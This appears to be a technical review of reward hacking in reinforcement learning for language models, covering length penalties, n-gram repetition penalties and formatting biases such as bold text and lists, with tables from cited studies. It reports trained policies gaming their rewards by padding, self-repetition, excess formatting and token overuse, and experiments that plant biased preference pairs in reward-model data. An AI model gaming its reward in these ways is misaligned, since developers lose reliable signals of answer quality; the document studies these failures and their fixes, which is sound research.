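Which model judges prefer also depends on the subject. In medicine, two judges not shown a rubric both preferred the untrained model, in 66% and 94% of pairs. The same judges preferred the rubric-trained policy almost every time in creative and other writing tasks, and in 76% and 55% of pairs in dialogue. In science they disagreed with each other. A rule with good precision on clinical advice could therefore flag mostly improvements in stories.

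### What a length penalty took away

In the GRPO experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, a length penalty lowered accuracy on trivia questions. The reward model was Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the models that give padded math answers lower scores. Without a penalty, the policy's answers grew by only 12 tokens on average, so there was hardly any growth to correct. The strongest penalty left answers 11% shorter than before training.

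| | Starting model | No penalty | 4 points per 100 tokens | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

A developer who checked only MMLU, a multiple-choice test, would have concluded that the penalty was harmless. The drop on TriviaQA is large, but its exact size is uncertain. Over four training runs with the strongest penalty, the 95% interval for accuracy was 29% to 52%. The policy's confidence also became less informative. The chance that a correct answer had higher confidence than an incorrect one fell from 72% to 65%.

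A trivia answer needs only a few words, so the penalty probably didn't cause the extra errors by cutting useful detail. The shortening was also measured on a different set of prompts. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged hedging, which reward models tend to score lower anyway, and so pushed the policy towards sounding certain. That could explain the rise in confidence, but it doesn't obviously explain why the policy got more answers wrong. They also did not test whether the reward favored confident answers more after the penalty was added.

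They call this outcome reward bias substitution, in which a fix for one unwanted feature strengthens another without improving the answers. They distinguish it from overcorrection, in which quality falls but no other unwanted feature grows stronger. They also prove that a developer can't distinguish either failure from a successful fix by scoring a fixed set of answers, and so has to examine what the policy writes after training. As a further example, they cite a 2025 study in which Miao and colleagues reran the length penalty from Singhal and colleagues on three newer models. The exploit that remained in those models was excessive refusal, which a word count would miss.

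### Why a correlation near zero can mislead

The padding test suggests that newer reward models penalize length, but simple correlations often suggest that they reward it. On RewardBench2, a benchmark with varied prompts, *One Bias After Another* found positive correlations between length and score for all five reward models it tested, from 0.27 to 0.61. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.533 on another benchmark for a standard reward model trained on Skywork preference data. Its debiasing method lowered the correlation only to 0.468.

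The RewardBench2 figures are pooled across all prompts. Like the length buckets in the 2023 analysis, they mix differences between prompts with any preference for the longer of two answers to the same prompt. Only that preference can reward a policy for writing more, because GRPO and best-of-n sampling both compare answers to the same prompt.

Removing the pooled correlation can create a bias that wasn't there. In an invented example, prompt A asks for a definition and prompt B asks for an essay, and the original reward doesn't depend on length within either prompt.

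| Prompt | Words | Original reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| A | 200 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| B | 300 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| B | 400 | 3.0 | 1.8 |

Across all four answers, length and the original reward have a correlation of 0.89, and the best-fit line rises by 0.8 points per 100 words. Subtracting that line and adding back the average reward of 2.0 gives the last column, where the pooled correlation is exactly zero. But the shorter answer to each prompt now scores 0.8 points higher than the longer one, so a policy trained on the corrected reward would learn to shorten its answers.

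Lamparth and colleagues found the same problem in a published correction by Huang and colleagues, which fits a curve to reward and length across all answers and subtracts it. They tested it on 64 answers to each of 512 prompts from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions. Over five reward models, the mean absolute correlation between reward and length across all answers fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, it rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The next table gives the within-prompt correlations before and after the correction, including a repeat on GSM8K.

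| Reward model | AlpacaEval before | AlpacaEval after | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.297 | 0.015 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 0.030 | 0.146 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.022 | 0.112 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | −0.005 | 0.134 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | −0.024 | 0.074 |

The correction helped the old DeBERTa model, which had a strong length bias. It left the four newer models favoring shorter answers on AlpacaEval and longer ones on GSM8K. A likely reason for the difference is that hard math problems get long answers and low scores, so the curve of reward against length, pooled across problems, slopes downwards. Subtracting it then adds reward for length on every problem. The correction mostly had small effects on quality, but it lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9% when AllenAI's model picked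 the best of 64 math answers.

Mahmoud and colleagues had the same problem with factual errors. In their pooled data, answers with higher rubric scores seemed to contain no more false claims than others, or even fewer, because hard prompts produced both low scores and many errors. Once they subtracted each prompt's average, higher rubric scores went with more false claims.

### What a length rule has to specify

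Before flagging long answers, a developer can pad a sample of correct answers and score both versions with the reward used in training. A length rule should look for long answers if padding raises the score, and for short ones if padding lowers it, as it should have with the frozen critic.

The rule should also compare each answer only with other answers to the same prompt. A single 2,000-character cutoff would flag the average medical answer that Mahmoud and colleagues' policy wrote before any training. It would almost never flag an answer in Lamparth and colleagues' runs, where a 256-token cap kept answers to roughly 1,000 characters.

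The baseline, as in the basil example, is the starting model's average length for the prompt. The medical policy's answers grew to 2.8 times that length, which calls for a closer look. The policy that Lamparth and colleagues trained without a penalty reached 1.06 times, so with a rule using this baseline they would have seen that there was almost nothing to penalize.

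## Repeated text and n-gram penalties in reasoning training

A policy rewarded for longer answers can lengthen them by repeating itself. A program can detect repetition more easily than other padding, because the copied passage and its original are in the same answer. The best documented case comes from models trained to write out a chain of thought, the working that precedes a final answer. The main reward in this kind of training usually comes from a program that compares the final answer with a known solution, so there may be no reward model to exploit. In the documented case, the models exploited an extra reward for length.

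### A reward for longer attempts

In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train Llama-3.1-8B on 7,500 competition math problems. The model had already learned to write long chains of thought by imitating QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba. When the only reward was one point for a correct answer, the chains of thought grew until they exceeded the context window of about 16,000 tokens, and training accuracy fell.

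To control the growth, the researchers made the reward depend on length as well as correctness:

| | Very short answer | Just under the length limit | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +2 | +1 | −10 |
| Wrong | −10 | 0 | −10 |

Between the short and long ends, the reward follows half a cosine wave. For a wrong answer of L tokens, with the limit of 14,336 tokens used in these runs, it is:

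reward = −5 − 5 cos(πL / 14,336)

On a problem the policy can't solve, going from 4,000 tokens to 10,000 raises the reward from −8.2 to −2.1. The extra length was supposed to give the policy room to try other approaches, but with enough training it lengthened its work on hard questions by repeating itself. The researchers had counted uses of "alternatively," as a sign of switching to a new approach, and these became less frequent. The problem was worse when training accuracy was low, because more answers were wrong and could gain reward from length.

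### The penalty line by line

Yeo and colleagues responded with a repetition penalty. Its inputs are the answer's tokens, their number l, an n-gram size N, a penalty P and a maximum length m. They set N to 40 and P to −0.05. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Take the first l tokens of the sequence.
2. Create an empty set of n-grams and a list of m zeros, one for each token position.
3. Starting at the first token, read the run of N tokens that begins there.
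4. If that run is already in the set, write P at all N positions it covers.
5. Add the run to the set, move forward one token, and repeat from step 3 until fewer than N tokens remain.
6. Return the list as a reward for each token.

The first occurrence of a passage receives no penalty. Step 4 sets a repeated token's penalty to P instead of adding P for each repeat, so a token inside several overlapping repeats is still penalized only 0.05. A 100-token passage copied word for word contains 61 repeated runs, but the penalty is 100 × 0.05, or 5 points.

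With this penalty, long exact copies lose more reward than they gain. An extra token in a wrong answer adds at most 0.0011 points of length reward, while the penalty for a copied token is more than 40 times as large. But a copied passage of 39 tokens is not penalized, and neither is a longer copy with one word changed every 30 tokens. A policy could still earn the length reward by paraphrasing itself.

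The penalty can also cancel the entire reward for a correct answer. It deducts 2 points for copying a single 40-token passage, and a correct answer earns at most 2 points.

### Penalizing the repeated tokens

A single repetition penalty for the whole answer doesn't identify the tokens that caused it. PPO credits each token with the rewards that come after it, and a discount factor γ shrinks each reward for every token in between. If the penalty comes at the end and isn't discounted, it lowers the credit of every token equally, including any correct algebra before the repeated text.

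Yeo and colleagues applied the penalty to the repeated tokens and gave it its own discount factor, γ. With γ = 0.99, a token 100 places before a repeated token receives 37% of that token's penalty, and a token 500 places before it receives less than 1%. Tokens after it receive none of that penalty. The reward for a correct answer needs a discount factor closer to 1, because a useful step may come thousands of tokens before the answer. The table shows percent accuracy on four benchmarks for different pairs of discount factors.

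| Correctness discount | Repetition discount | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro-1k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | | 50.4 | 3.5 | 20.6 | 32.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 55.7 | 5.0 | 25.7 | 34.5 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 58.0 | 4.6 | 26.0 | 36.5 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 57.8 | 3.8 | 24.5 | 33.3 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 53.5 | 2.1 | 19.5 | 30.7 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 55.2 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 32.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 47.9 | 0.2 | 15.6 | 25.5 |

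Discounting the correctness reward was clearly harmful. With a discount factor of 0.99, the trained model did worse than the starting model on all four benchmarks. The evidence that discounting the repetition penalty helps is weaker. A factor of 0.999 raised accuracy on three benchmarks by 0.3 to 2.3 points, but 0.99 did worse than no discount on every benchmark except MATH-500. All of these runs applied the penalty to the repeated tokens. The researchers report that this worked better than one penalty for the whole answer, but they give no figures.

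The paper also compares training with and without the penalty. The run with the penalty produced shorter chains of thought and better benchmark results, but the paper shows these results only as charts. It doesn't report how much of the reward gain came from repetition. This would have been easy to calculate for wrong answers, because the length reward is a known formula. If 6,000 tokens of a 10,000-token wrong answer are copies, deleting them lowers its reward from −2.1 to −8.2.

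Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025), in *Gazal-R1*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice medical questions with a similar length reward, and it too exploited the reward by repeating phrases. They added one penalty per answer, based on repeated three-word runs above a threshold. Around step 526, the model began adding meaningless filler and its repetition score worsened sharply, so the score was also useful as a warning sign. They did not publish a run without the penalty or estimate how much of the reward gain came from repetition.

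### Counting repeats in a 19-word text

Researchers measure repetition in several ways, and the results can differ a lot for the same text. Here is an invented piece of reasoning:

2x plus 3 is 13, so x is 5. Check: x is 5, so 2x plus 3 is 13.

Ignoring punctuation, it has 19 words and therefore 17 three-word runs. In order, with the repeats in italics, they are:

The worked solution "2x plus 3 is 13 so x is 5 check x is 5 so 2x plus 3 is 13" contains 17 trigrams, four of which repeat earlier ones: "x is 5", "2x plus 3", "plus 3 is" and "3 is 13". All four repeats occur where the solution checks its answer.

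| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | 4 / 17 | 24% |
| Ratio of distinct runs to all runs | 13 / 17 | 76% |
| Words inside the repeated runs | 8 / 19 | 42% |
| Longest repeated passage ("2x plus 3 is 13") | 5 / 19 | 26% |

A rule that flags answers with more than 20% repeated runs would flag this text, although the solution is correct and the check is useful. If the rule counted five-word runs instead, only 1 of 15 (7%) would be a repeat, and it would not flag the text.

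The first two measures contain the same information, since they always add up to 100%. The third is higher because a single repeated run covers three words. A threshold chosen for one measure therefore shouldn't be used with another.

The measures also behave differently as answers get longer. Ordinary phrases such as "so we have" recur in any long solution, so the fraction of repeated runs tends to rise even when nothing is wrong. The longest repeated passage tends to shrink as a fraction of the answer. A 40-word copy makes up 40% of a 100-word answer but 1% of a 4,000-word one. Measuring the longest repeated passage is better for finding one long copy than many short ones.

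In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the longest repeated passage to measure repetition while training a model on math without an answer key. The reward depended on whether the final answer was valid mathematics in the required box and on the solution's length, with the highest reward at half the length limit. At first, the model repeated the command that draws the box many times, but repetition fell sharply within 15 steps and stayed low.

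That average hid some loops. In one published answer, the policy had to find how many dogs, x, to reassign between two dog walkers. It set up the wrong equation and got x = 0, which the question had ruled out. It then repeatedly said it would solve the problem step by step again, wrote the same equations, and got zero. Xin and colleagues suggest that such redundancy may exploit the length reward, but they do not calculate its share of the gain. When they tried a reward that simply rose with length, 52.9% of answers hit the limit by step 54.

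The unit in which a rule counts repetition also matters. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes a model that writes text one byte (roughly one English letter) at a time. A rule banning repetition byte by byte would have triggered falsely on 41% of the steps in generating normal text.

### When the penalty lowered accuracy

*HAPO* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2025) trained models to solve math problems in fewer tokens. It records the shortest correct answer to each problem and rewards correct answers that are shorter. One experiment on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, also subtracted the fraction of tokens inside repeated 3-grams from the reward, with a weight of 1.0. The table gives accuracy and average length in tokens. The last row is a separate experiment with no repetition penalty, in which answers had to be shorter than the average of earlier correct answers instead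 of the shortest.

| | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 83.7%, 2,066 | 79.2%, 6,449 | 29.4%, 14,615 |
| HAPO | 79.1%, 661 | 81.1%, 2,978 | 26.6%, 8,171 |
| HAPO with repetition penalty | 73.6%, 404 | 73.1%, 2,782 | 17.7%, 6,996 |
| HAPO with average length as target | 74.5%, 413 | 74.9%, 2,676 | 18.3%, 7,487 |

The penalty shortened answers further but lowered accuracy by about 5 points on GSM8K, 8 on MATH500 and 9 on AIME2024. Huang and colleagues suspect the penalty was too strong and suggest using larger n-grams and a lower weight.

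The penalty also had little to fix. HAPO never rewards extra length, so a policy has no incentive to pad its answers with repetition. The paper doesn't measure whether repetition increases reward.

The penalty also removed the guarantee that a correct answer outscores a wrong one. Without the penalty, a correct answer scores at least 0.3 and a wrong answer scores at most zero. With it, a correct answer longer than the record can score lower than a short wrong one if its repeated fraction is more than 0.3 higher than the wrong answer's. Mathematical text can easily repeat that much, as the 42% in the example above suggests. It isn't known how often this happened in training.

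The policy in the last row of the table had no repetition penalty, but its answers were about as short and nearly as inaccurate. The damage may therefore have come from too much pressure to be brief rather than from the loss of useful repetition in particular. A 3-gram penalty adds to that pressure because shorter answers have fewer chances to repeat anything.

Lowering the weight might help less than expected. GRPO usually divides the difference between each answer's reward and the group average by the spread of rewards in the group, and Huang and colleagues sampled only two answers per problem. With two answers, the better one is reinforced equally whether its reward is higher by 0.01 or by 1, so a smaller weight matters only when it changes which answer scores higher. When they halved the weight on their length reward, average accuracy fell from 62.2% to 59.6%, and they suspected this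 scaling was the cause.

### Sparing useful repetition

Any exact-match rule will also catch some repetition that readers need. The lengths below are rough guesses.

| Useful repetition | Typical copied run | Change that would spare it |
|---|---|---|
| Equation restated before the next step | 5 to 20 tokens | Larger n |
| Check that substitutes the result back | 5 to 20 tokens | Larger n, or a threshold |
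| Code with similar functions or tests | Up to several lines | Exempt code blocks |
| Table with the same value in many cells | Short, but frequent | Exempt table rows |
| Refrain in a song or poem | Whole lines or verses | Exempt by type of request |

With N = 40, the penalty from Yeo and colleagues would not apply to most restated equations, while a 3-gram rule would penalize nearly all of them. A larger N also misses more padding, and it can make learning harder because fewer tokens receive any signal.

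*Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) found smaller n-grams more effective for this reason, though in a different task. It trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer questions about long documents, rewarding the model for repeating text from relevant passages and penalizing it for repeating text from irrelevant ones. This avoids penalizing useful copying, but someone has to mark the relevant passages, so the reward can't be computed from the answer's text alone.

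The weight of the penalty can vary with the amount of repetition. *OmniVL-Guard* (2026), which trains a detector of forged images and text, penalizes every repeated 3-gram, up to one point per answer. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) penalizes repetition only above a threshold, which allows a normal amount without penalty. *Logics-STEM* (2026) rewards longer reasoning on wrong answers, much as Yeo and colleagues did, but multiplies the length reward by a factor that falls as repetition rises. This factor removes the reward for padding without changing the reward for a correct answer, so it would have avoided the reversal that was possible in HAPO.

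Developers can also discourage repetition while a model generates text, without further training, but this has similar side effects. *Typhoon OCR 2* (2026), about a model that transcribes documents, warns that a repetition penalty can discourage valid repeats, such as the same digit in several table cells. According to *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), the standard controls can't distinguish harmless reuse, such as a line break in a template, from the start of a loop. Its own method increases the penalty exponentially with the length of the matching passage.

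A training penalty can also fail because the loops don't appear during training. In early runs of *Typhoon OCR 2*, the model sampled its training answers at a temperature of 1.0, which makes word choice fairly random. Few answers ran on to the length limit, so there was little to penalize. When the model always chose the most likely next token, it still repeated itself as much as before. The developers lowered the temperature to 0.8 to keep some runaway answers in training, although other settings also differed between the runs.

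N-gram rules miss some kinds of repetition. *ATLAS* (2026) trained a model to reason about images and rewarded it for using special tokens that stand for visual operations. Without a penalty for overusing them, the model produced up to 18.7 of these tokens per answer to collect the reward, and its average on the visual benchmark BLINK was 47.0, compared with 51.3 with the penalty. If the words between the tokens differ, a 3-gram rule will miss the overuse, but counting the tokens will catch it. The experiment measured the drop in benchmark score but not how much of the reward gain came from the extra tokens. Rules that check each answer separately also miss a stock phrase that appears once in every answer.

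### Repetition in stories scored by a judge

None of the formulas above applies when a judge scores the text against a rubric, but repetition can still increase. *Rubric Curriculum RL* trained Qwen3-4B to write short stories. In ordinary rubric training, a judge scored each story against a fixed list of criteria. In the paper's own method, the judge compared two stories on one criterion at a time, and a new criterion joined the list every 100 steps. The repetition score below comes from earlier work by Paech and isn't on the same scale as the percentages above. GPT-5.2 judged the comparisons with the starting model.

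| | N-gram repetition score | Win rate against starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 11.51 | |
| Ordinary rubric training | 13.58 | 57.5% |
| Rubric Curriculum RL | 7.52 | 73.9% |

Ordinary rubric training raised the repetition score by 18%, while the new method lowered it by 35%. During ordinary training, the reward rose almost to its maximum, but the win rate did not consistently improve. The researchers present the extra repetition as a sign of reward hacking and suggest that policies exploit judges that overlook redundant wording.

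That is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the reward gain came from repetition. The judge may have rewarded repeated text or merely failed to penalize it. The policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its word choices are, also fell to 73% of its starting value, compared with 93% under the new method. This loss of variety could have caused the repetition even if repetition earned no reward.

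Language models also repeat themselves without being rewarded for it. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) cites a 2022 finding by Xu and colleagues that the more often a model has repeated a sentence, the more likely it is to repeat it again. The stories' scores should therefore be compared with the starting model's score of 11.51, and a score above zero isn't evidence of an exploit.

Three professional annotators preferred the new method's stories to the starting model's 70.5% of the time. The training changed much else about the stories, so this doesn't show that the annotators disliked repetition. Edited pairs of stories that differ only in the repeated passages could isolate the effect of repetition on the judge's scores and on readers' choices.

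## Lists, bold text and emojis in reward models

Formatting is another easy way for a policy to raise its score. Chat models usually write in Markdown, which marks bold text with double asterisks and starts list items with a hyphen or number, so both are simple to count. Reward models differ greatly in how they score bold text and lists.

### The same answer with and without the pattern

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested this with edited pairs of answers. They took prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers, and collected answers from seven open chat models. For each pattern, such as bold text, they picked 200 answers that contained it and made a second version of each without it. A model that ignores the pattern should pick each version about 50% of the time, counting a tie as half a win.

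The table shows the percentage of comparisons that the version with the pattern won. GPT-4 Turbo is a judge. The other six are models trained on preference data, though two of them (the pairwise model and Skywork-Critic) compare answers directly instead of scoring each one.

| | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 80.5 | 87.3 |
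| ArmoRM | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 34.5 | 27.0 |
| Pairwise model | 97.0 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 64.3 | 84.8 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 28.5 | 64.5 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3 | 88.8 | 97.3 | 77.8 | 75.0 |
| Zephyr | 37.5 | 50.0 | 26.5 | 72.0 | 58.0 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 38.0 | 62.0 |

With 200 pairs, a model with no preference for a format would usually choose it between 43% and 57% of the time. Most of the results are well outside that range. Bold text wins at least 95% of the time with four of the six trained models but only 37.5% with Zephyr. The win rate for emojis ranges from 15% with FsfairX to 97% with Skywork-Critic. An emoji flag could therefore catch an exploit under Skywork-Critic, but under FsfairX a policy would usually lose reward by adding emojis.

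Two of the figures for lists are doubtful because they don't match the paper's detailed counts. In those counts, GPT-4 Turbo chose the list in 44.5% of pairs and declared a tie in 53%, which makes 71%, counting each tie as half, rather than the reported 75.8%. For Zephyr, the detailed counts give 82%, but the main table has 50%.

A win rate also doesn't measure how much reward the pattern earns. Reward models rarely give two answers exactly the same score, so one that adds 0.01 points for bold text would show the same 100% win rate as one that adds two points, even though a policy would respond very differently to them during training.

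A win rate above 50% isn't necessarily a mistake either. A chat model had used the pattern in the original answers, and a list of ingredients may well be harder to read as a paragraph. No people judged these pairs, so the test shows that rewards respond to formatting but not that the formatting makes answers worse for readers. Some of GPT-4's choices are hard to defend, though. On a question about the length of a building's shadow, it preferred answer B to answer A, then preferred A to B once A had bold text, although both answers gave the same correct length. The paper prints two such reversals, which were presumably picked to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how common it is.

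### Where the preferences come from

The preferences partly follow the training data. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the paper, reports that the dataset behind FsfairX has lists in 15.0% of preferred answers and 10.8% of rejected ones. Emojis are rare, appearing in 0.49% of preferred answers and 0.61% of rejected ones, yet FsfairX scored the version with emojis lower in 85% of the edited pairs. A slight tendency in the labels became a consistent one in the reward model, as it did with length in the 2023 runs.

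Correcting a reward model for other biases can also change its formatting preferences. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX trained further on data designed to remove several known biases, but not formatting bias. The win rate for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, while the win rate for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

Zhang and colleagues tested how little data it takes to create a preference for a pattern. They began with UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored answers from several models, and kept 71,600 pairs with a clear difference in score. They removed every pair that contained the pattern under study, then added a small number of edited pairs in which the version with the pattern was always labeled as preferred. They trained a Llama-3-8B reward model on each mixture and tested it on the 200 pairs per pattern.

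| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | Bold win rate | List win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not tested | 79.5% |

Each row for bold and lists comes from a separate reward model. A few hundred planted pairs raised the preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88% and the preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%. Most of the change for lists came with the first 0.14%, which is at most about 100 pairs.

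The experiment's design makes it easy to plant a formatting bias. The two answers in a planted pair differ only in formatting, so the reward model can fit the label only by rewarding the format. The remaining pairs don't contain the pattern, so they don't counteract this bias. In ordinary data, some well-formatted answers lose, so the same few hundred pairs might have less effect.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude from the first row that removing all examples of bold text doesn't fully remove the preference for it. The evidence is weak, since 57.5% is only just outside the range expected by chance.

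### How training amplified the pattern

The next step was to train policies against a reward model with both preferences planted (0.7% bold pairs and 1.4% list pairs). The starting model, a supervised fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, rarely used bold text. Zhang and colleagues compared three methods, using 60,000 prompts in total for both versions of DPO:

- In offline DPO, the starting model wrote five answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best and worst, and the policy trained on those pairs.
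- Iterative DPO did the same in three rounds of 20,000 prompts, with the latest version of the policy writing the answers each time.
- PPO scored new answers from the policy throughout training.

The last column below gives the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 after its correction for length.

| | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
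| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |

Fresh answers matter because a policy can learn to use bold text only if some of the answers being compared contain it. If the starting model uses bold text in 0.37% of answers, whatever the prompt, a set of five will include a bold answer for only about 2% of prompts. Offline DPO never updates those answers, so adding prompts doesn't raise the percentage. After its first round, iterative DPO used bold text about as often as offline DPO did at the end (4.2% of answers). At that rate, about 19% of the sets in the second round would include a bold answer. The reward model would tend to pick that answer, so the policy would use more bold text, and more of the answers compared in the third round would contain it.

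That is probably only part of the explanation. Iterative DPO also reset its reference model after each round, which weakened the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The result for lists is also less clear, since PPO ended only two points above offline DPO. Lists were already common in the starting model's answers, so even offline training had plenty of examples to learn from.

This kind of growth can happen without planted pairs. Dong and colleagues trained an earlier iterative DPO model from the same starting point without planted pairs, and it used bold text in 41.5% of its answers. When Zhang and colleagues ran offline DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already used a lot of formatting, lists and bold text became more common even with the reward model whose data contained neither. Choosing the best of several answers also increased formatting, without any training. With the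 reward model that had both planted preferences, adding more candidates raised the share of chosen answers with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%.

The AlpacaEval win rates suggest that the policies may also have improved in other ways. But the benchmark's judge is a version of GPT-4, and correcting for length doesn't remove the judge's preference for formatting. Scores on math and coding tests hardly changed, apart from a rise of about four points on GSM8K with iterative DPO and a fall of about three with PPO.

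The share of the reward gain explained by formatting is unknown for all of these runs. The regression method described earlier needs the reward that bold text adds and the total gain, and the paper reports neither. Iterative DPO raised the fraction of answers with bold text by 0.265. If bold text added 0.5 points to an answer and the average reward rose by 1.0, bold text would explain about 13% of the gain. If it added only 0.05 points, the share would be about 1%. Both numbers could easily be found by taking answers from before and after training, removing their formatting and scoring them again.

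### Deleting pairs or splitting the reward

The obvious way to use a formatting rule is to delete every preference pair it flags. When Zhang and colleagues did this for lists and bold text together, they deleted 57% of the pairs. This is less surprising given how common lists are. In a standard version of UltraFeedback, 35% of preferred answers and 28% of rejected ones contain a list, so a large fraction of pairs have a list on at least one side.

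Their alternative keeps all the pairs and trains a reward model with two outputs. One output, r_A, is supposed to measure quality, and the other, r_D, is supposed to absorb the effect of formatting. The method adapts an earlier one for length. During training, the sum of the two has to predict which answer people preferred:

ranking loss = −log σ(r_A(y₊) + r_D(y₊) − r_A(y₋) − r_D(y₋))

Here y₊ is the preferred answer, y₋ is the rejected one, and σ turns the difference in reward into a Bradley–Terry probability. A second loss decides which output gets the credit for formatting. It uses the same count c as a flag would, such as the number of list items or bold words:

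correlation loss = |ρ(r_A, c)| − ρ(r_D, c)

ρ is the correlation across a batch of answers. The loss is lowest when r_A has no correlation with the count and r_D rises with it in a straight line. For example, take four answers with 0, 0, 4 and 4 list items. If r_A is 1, 2, 1, 2 and r_D is 0, 0, 1, 1, the correlations are 0 and 1, and the loss is −1, its minimum. If the two outputs swapped scores, it would be +1. The full training objective is:

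total loss = ranking loss + w × (correlation loss for preferred answers + correlation loss for rejected answers)

The weight w was 0.1 or 0.2. After training, developers discard r_D and use r_A as the reward. (The paper says that the evaluation used r_D, which looks like a slip, since r_D is the output that follows the count.)

The next table compares the two approaches. The last four columns give accuracy on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known labels, excluding pairs in which only one answer had the formatting.

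| | Bold win rate | List win rate | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Flagged pairs deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |
| Two-part reward | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |

Both methods brought the preferences close to neutral. Deletion lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points in every category, while the two-part reward raised it on reasoning and kept it about the same elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of data, which is plausible, but they didn't test a reward model trained after deleting a random 57% of pairs. They also didn't try deleting only the pairs in which one answer has the formatting and the other doesn't, which are the pairs most likely to create a preference for it.

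The two-part reward needed an adjustment for rare patterns. Only about 3% of UltraFeedback answers contain bold text, so many batches have none, which leaves the correlation undefined. The researchers grouped the pairs by whether they contained the pattern and skipped the correlation loss when every count was zero. In the run that corrected only for bold text with w = 0.1, this raised accuracy on the Chat category from 84.2% to 98.0%.

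The correlation loss mixes answers to different prompts, as the pooled length corrections did, so r_A could be uncorrelated with the count overall and still score a list higher than another answer to the same prompt. The edited pairs check for this because both versions answer the same prompt, and their win rates near 50% suggest that r_A didn't score lists higher here.

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* repeats the test with a different method. A small classifier tries to predict how the two answers differ in formatting from the reward model's internal state, and training makes this prediction harder. Bold text won 51.2% of the time and lists won 52.0%. The new reward model was also more accurate than the two-part reward in every category except Chat. But it started from Llama-3.1-8B, while the figures for the other methods are identical to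 those that Zhang and colleagues got with Llama-3-8B. Some of the improvement may come from the newer starting model.

### Does removing the preference cost accuracy?

RM-Bench is a reward model benchmark designed to separate style from correctness. Each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in Easy comparisons, both answers have the same style in Normal ones, and the wrong answer has the more elaborate style in Hard ones. A reward model that ignored style would do about equally well on all three, so the gap in accuracy between Easy and Hard shows how much style affects a model's choices. This gap combines the effects of length and Markdown.

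Some corrections can be applied to a reward model after it has been trained. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used 500 answers with and without Markdown to find internal features that respond to formatting, then switched off ten of them. One of the features it found responds to the double asterisks around bold text. A cruder version that subtracted the average difference between the two kinds of answer left the reward models performing close to chance.

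Another approach changes how much each training pair counts. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, estimated how each pair affected a reward model's errors on RM-Bench, gave every pair a new weight, and retrained the model.

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, combined internal edits with simple counts:

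1. For 500 benchmark examples, count the characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers in the answers. Also measure how many of an answer's words come from the prompt.
2. Find the neurons in the reward model whose activity goes up or down most consistently with each count.
3. When scoring a new answer, replace the activity of those neurons with their median values.

The aim is to estimate what the rewards would be if the two answers were equal in these features. If m(y) stands for the activity of the chosen neurons on answer y, and m* for the medians, the comparison changes from r(y₁, m(y₁)) − r(y₂, m(y₂)) to:

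r(y₁, m*) − r(y₂, m*)

This is a causal estimate only if the chosen neurons carry all of the formatting features' effect and nothing else. If some of them also respond to quality, fixing their values removes information about quality. If other neurons also respond to formatting, some of the effect remains.

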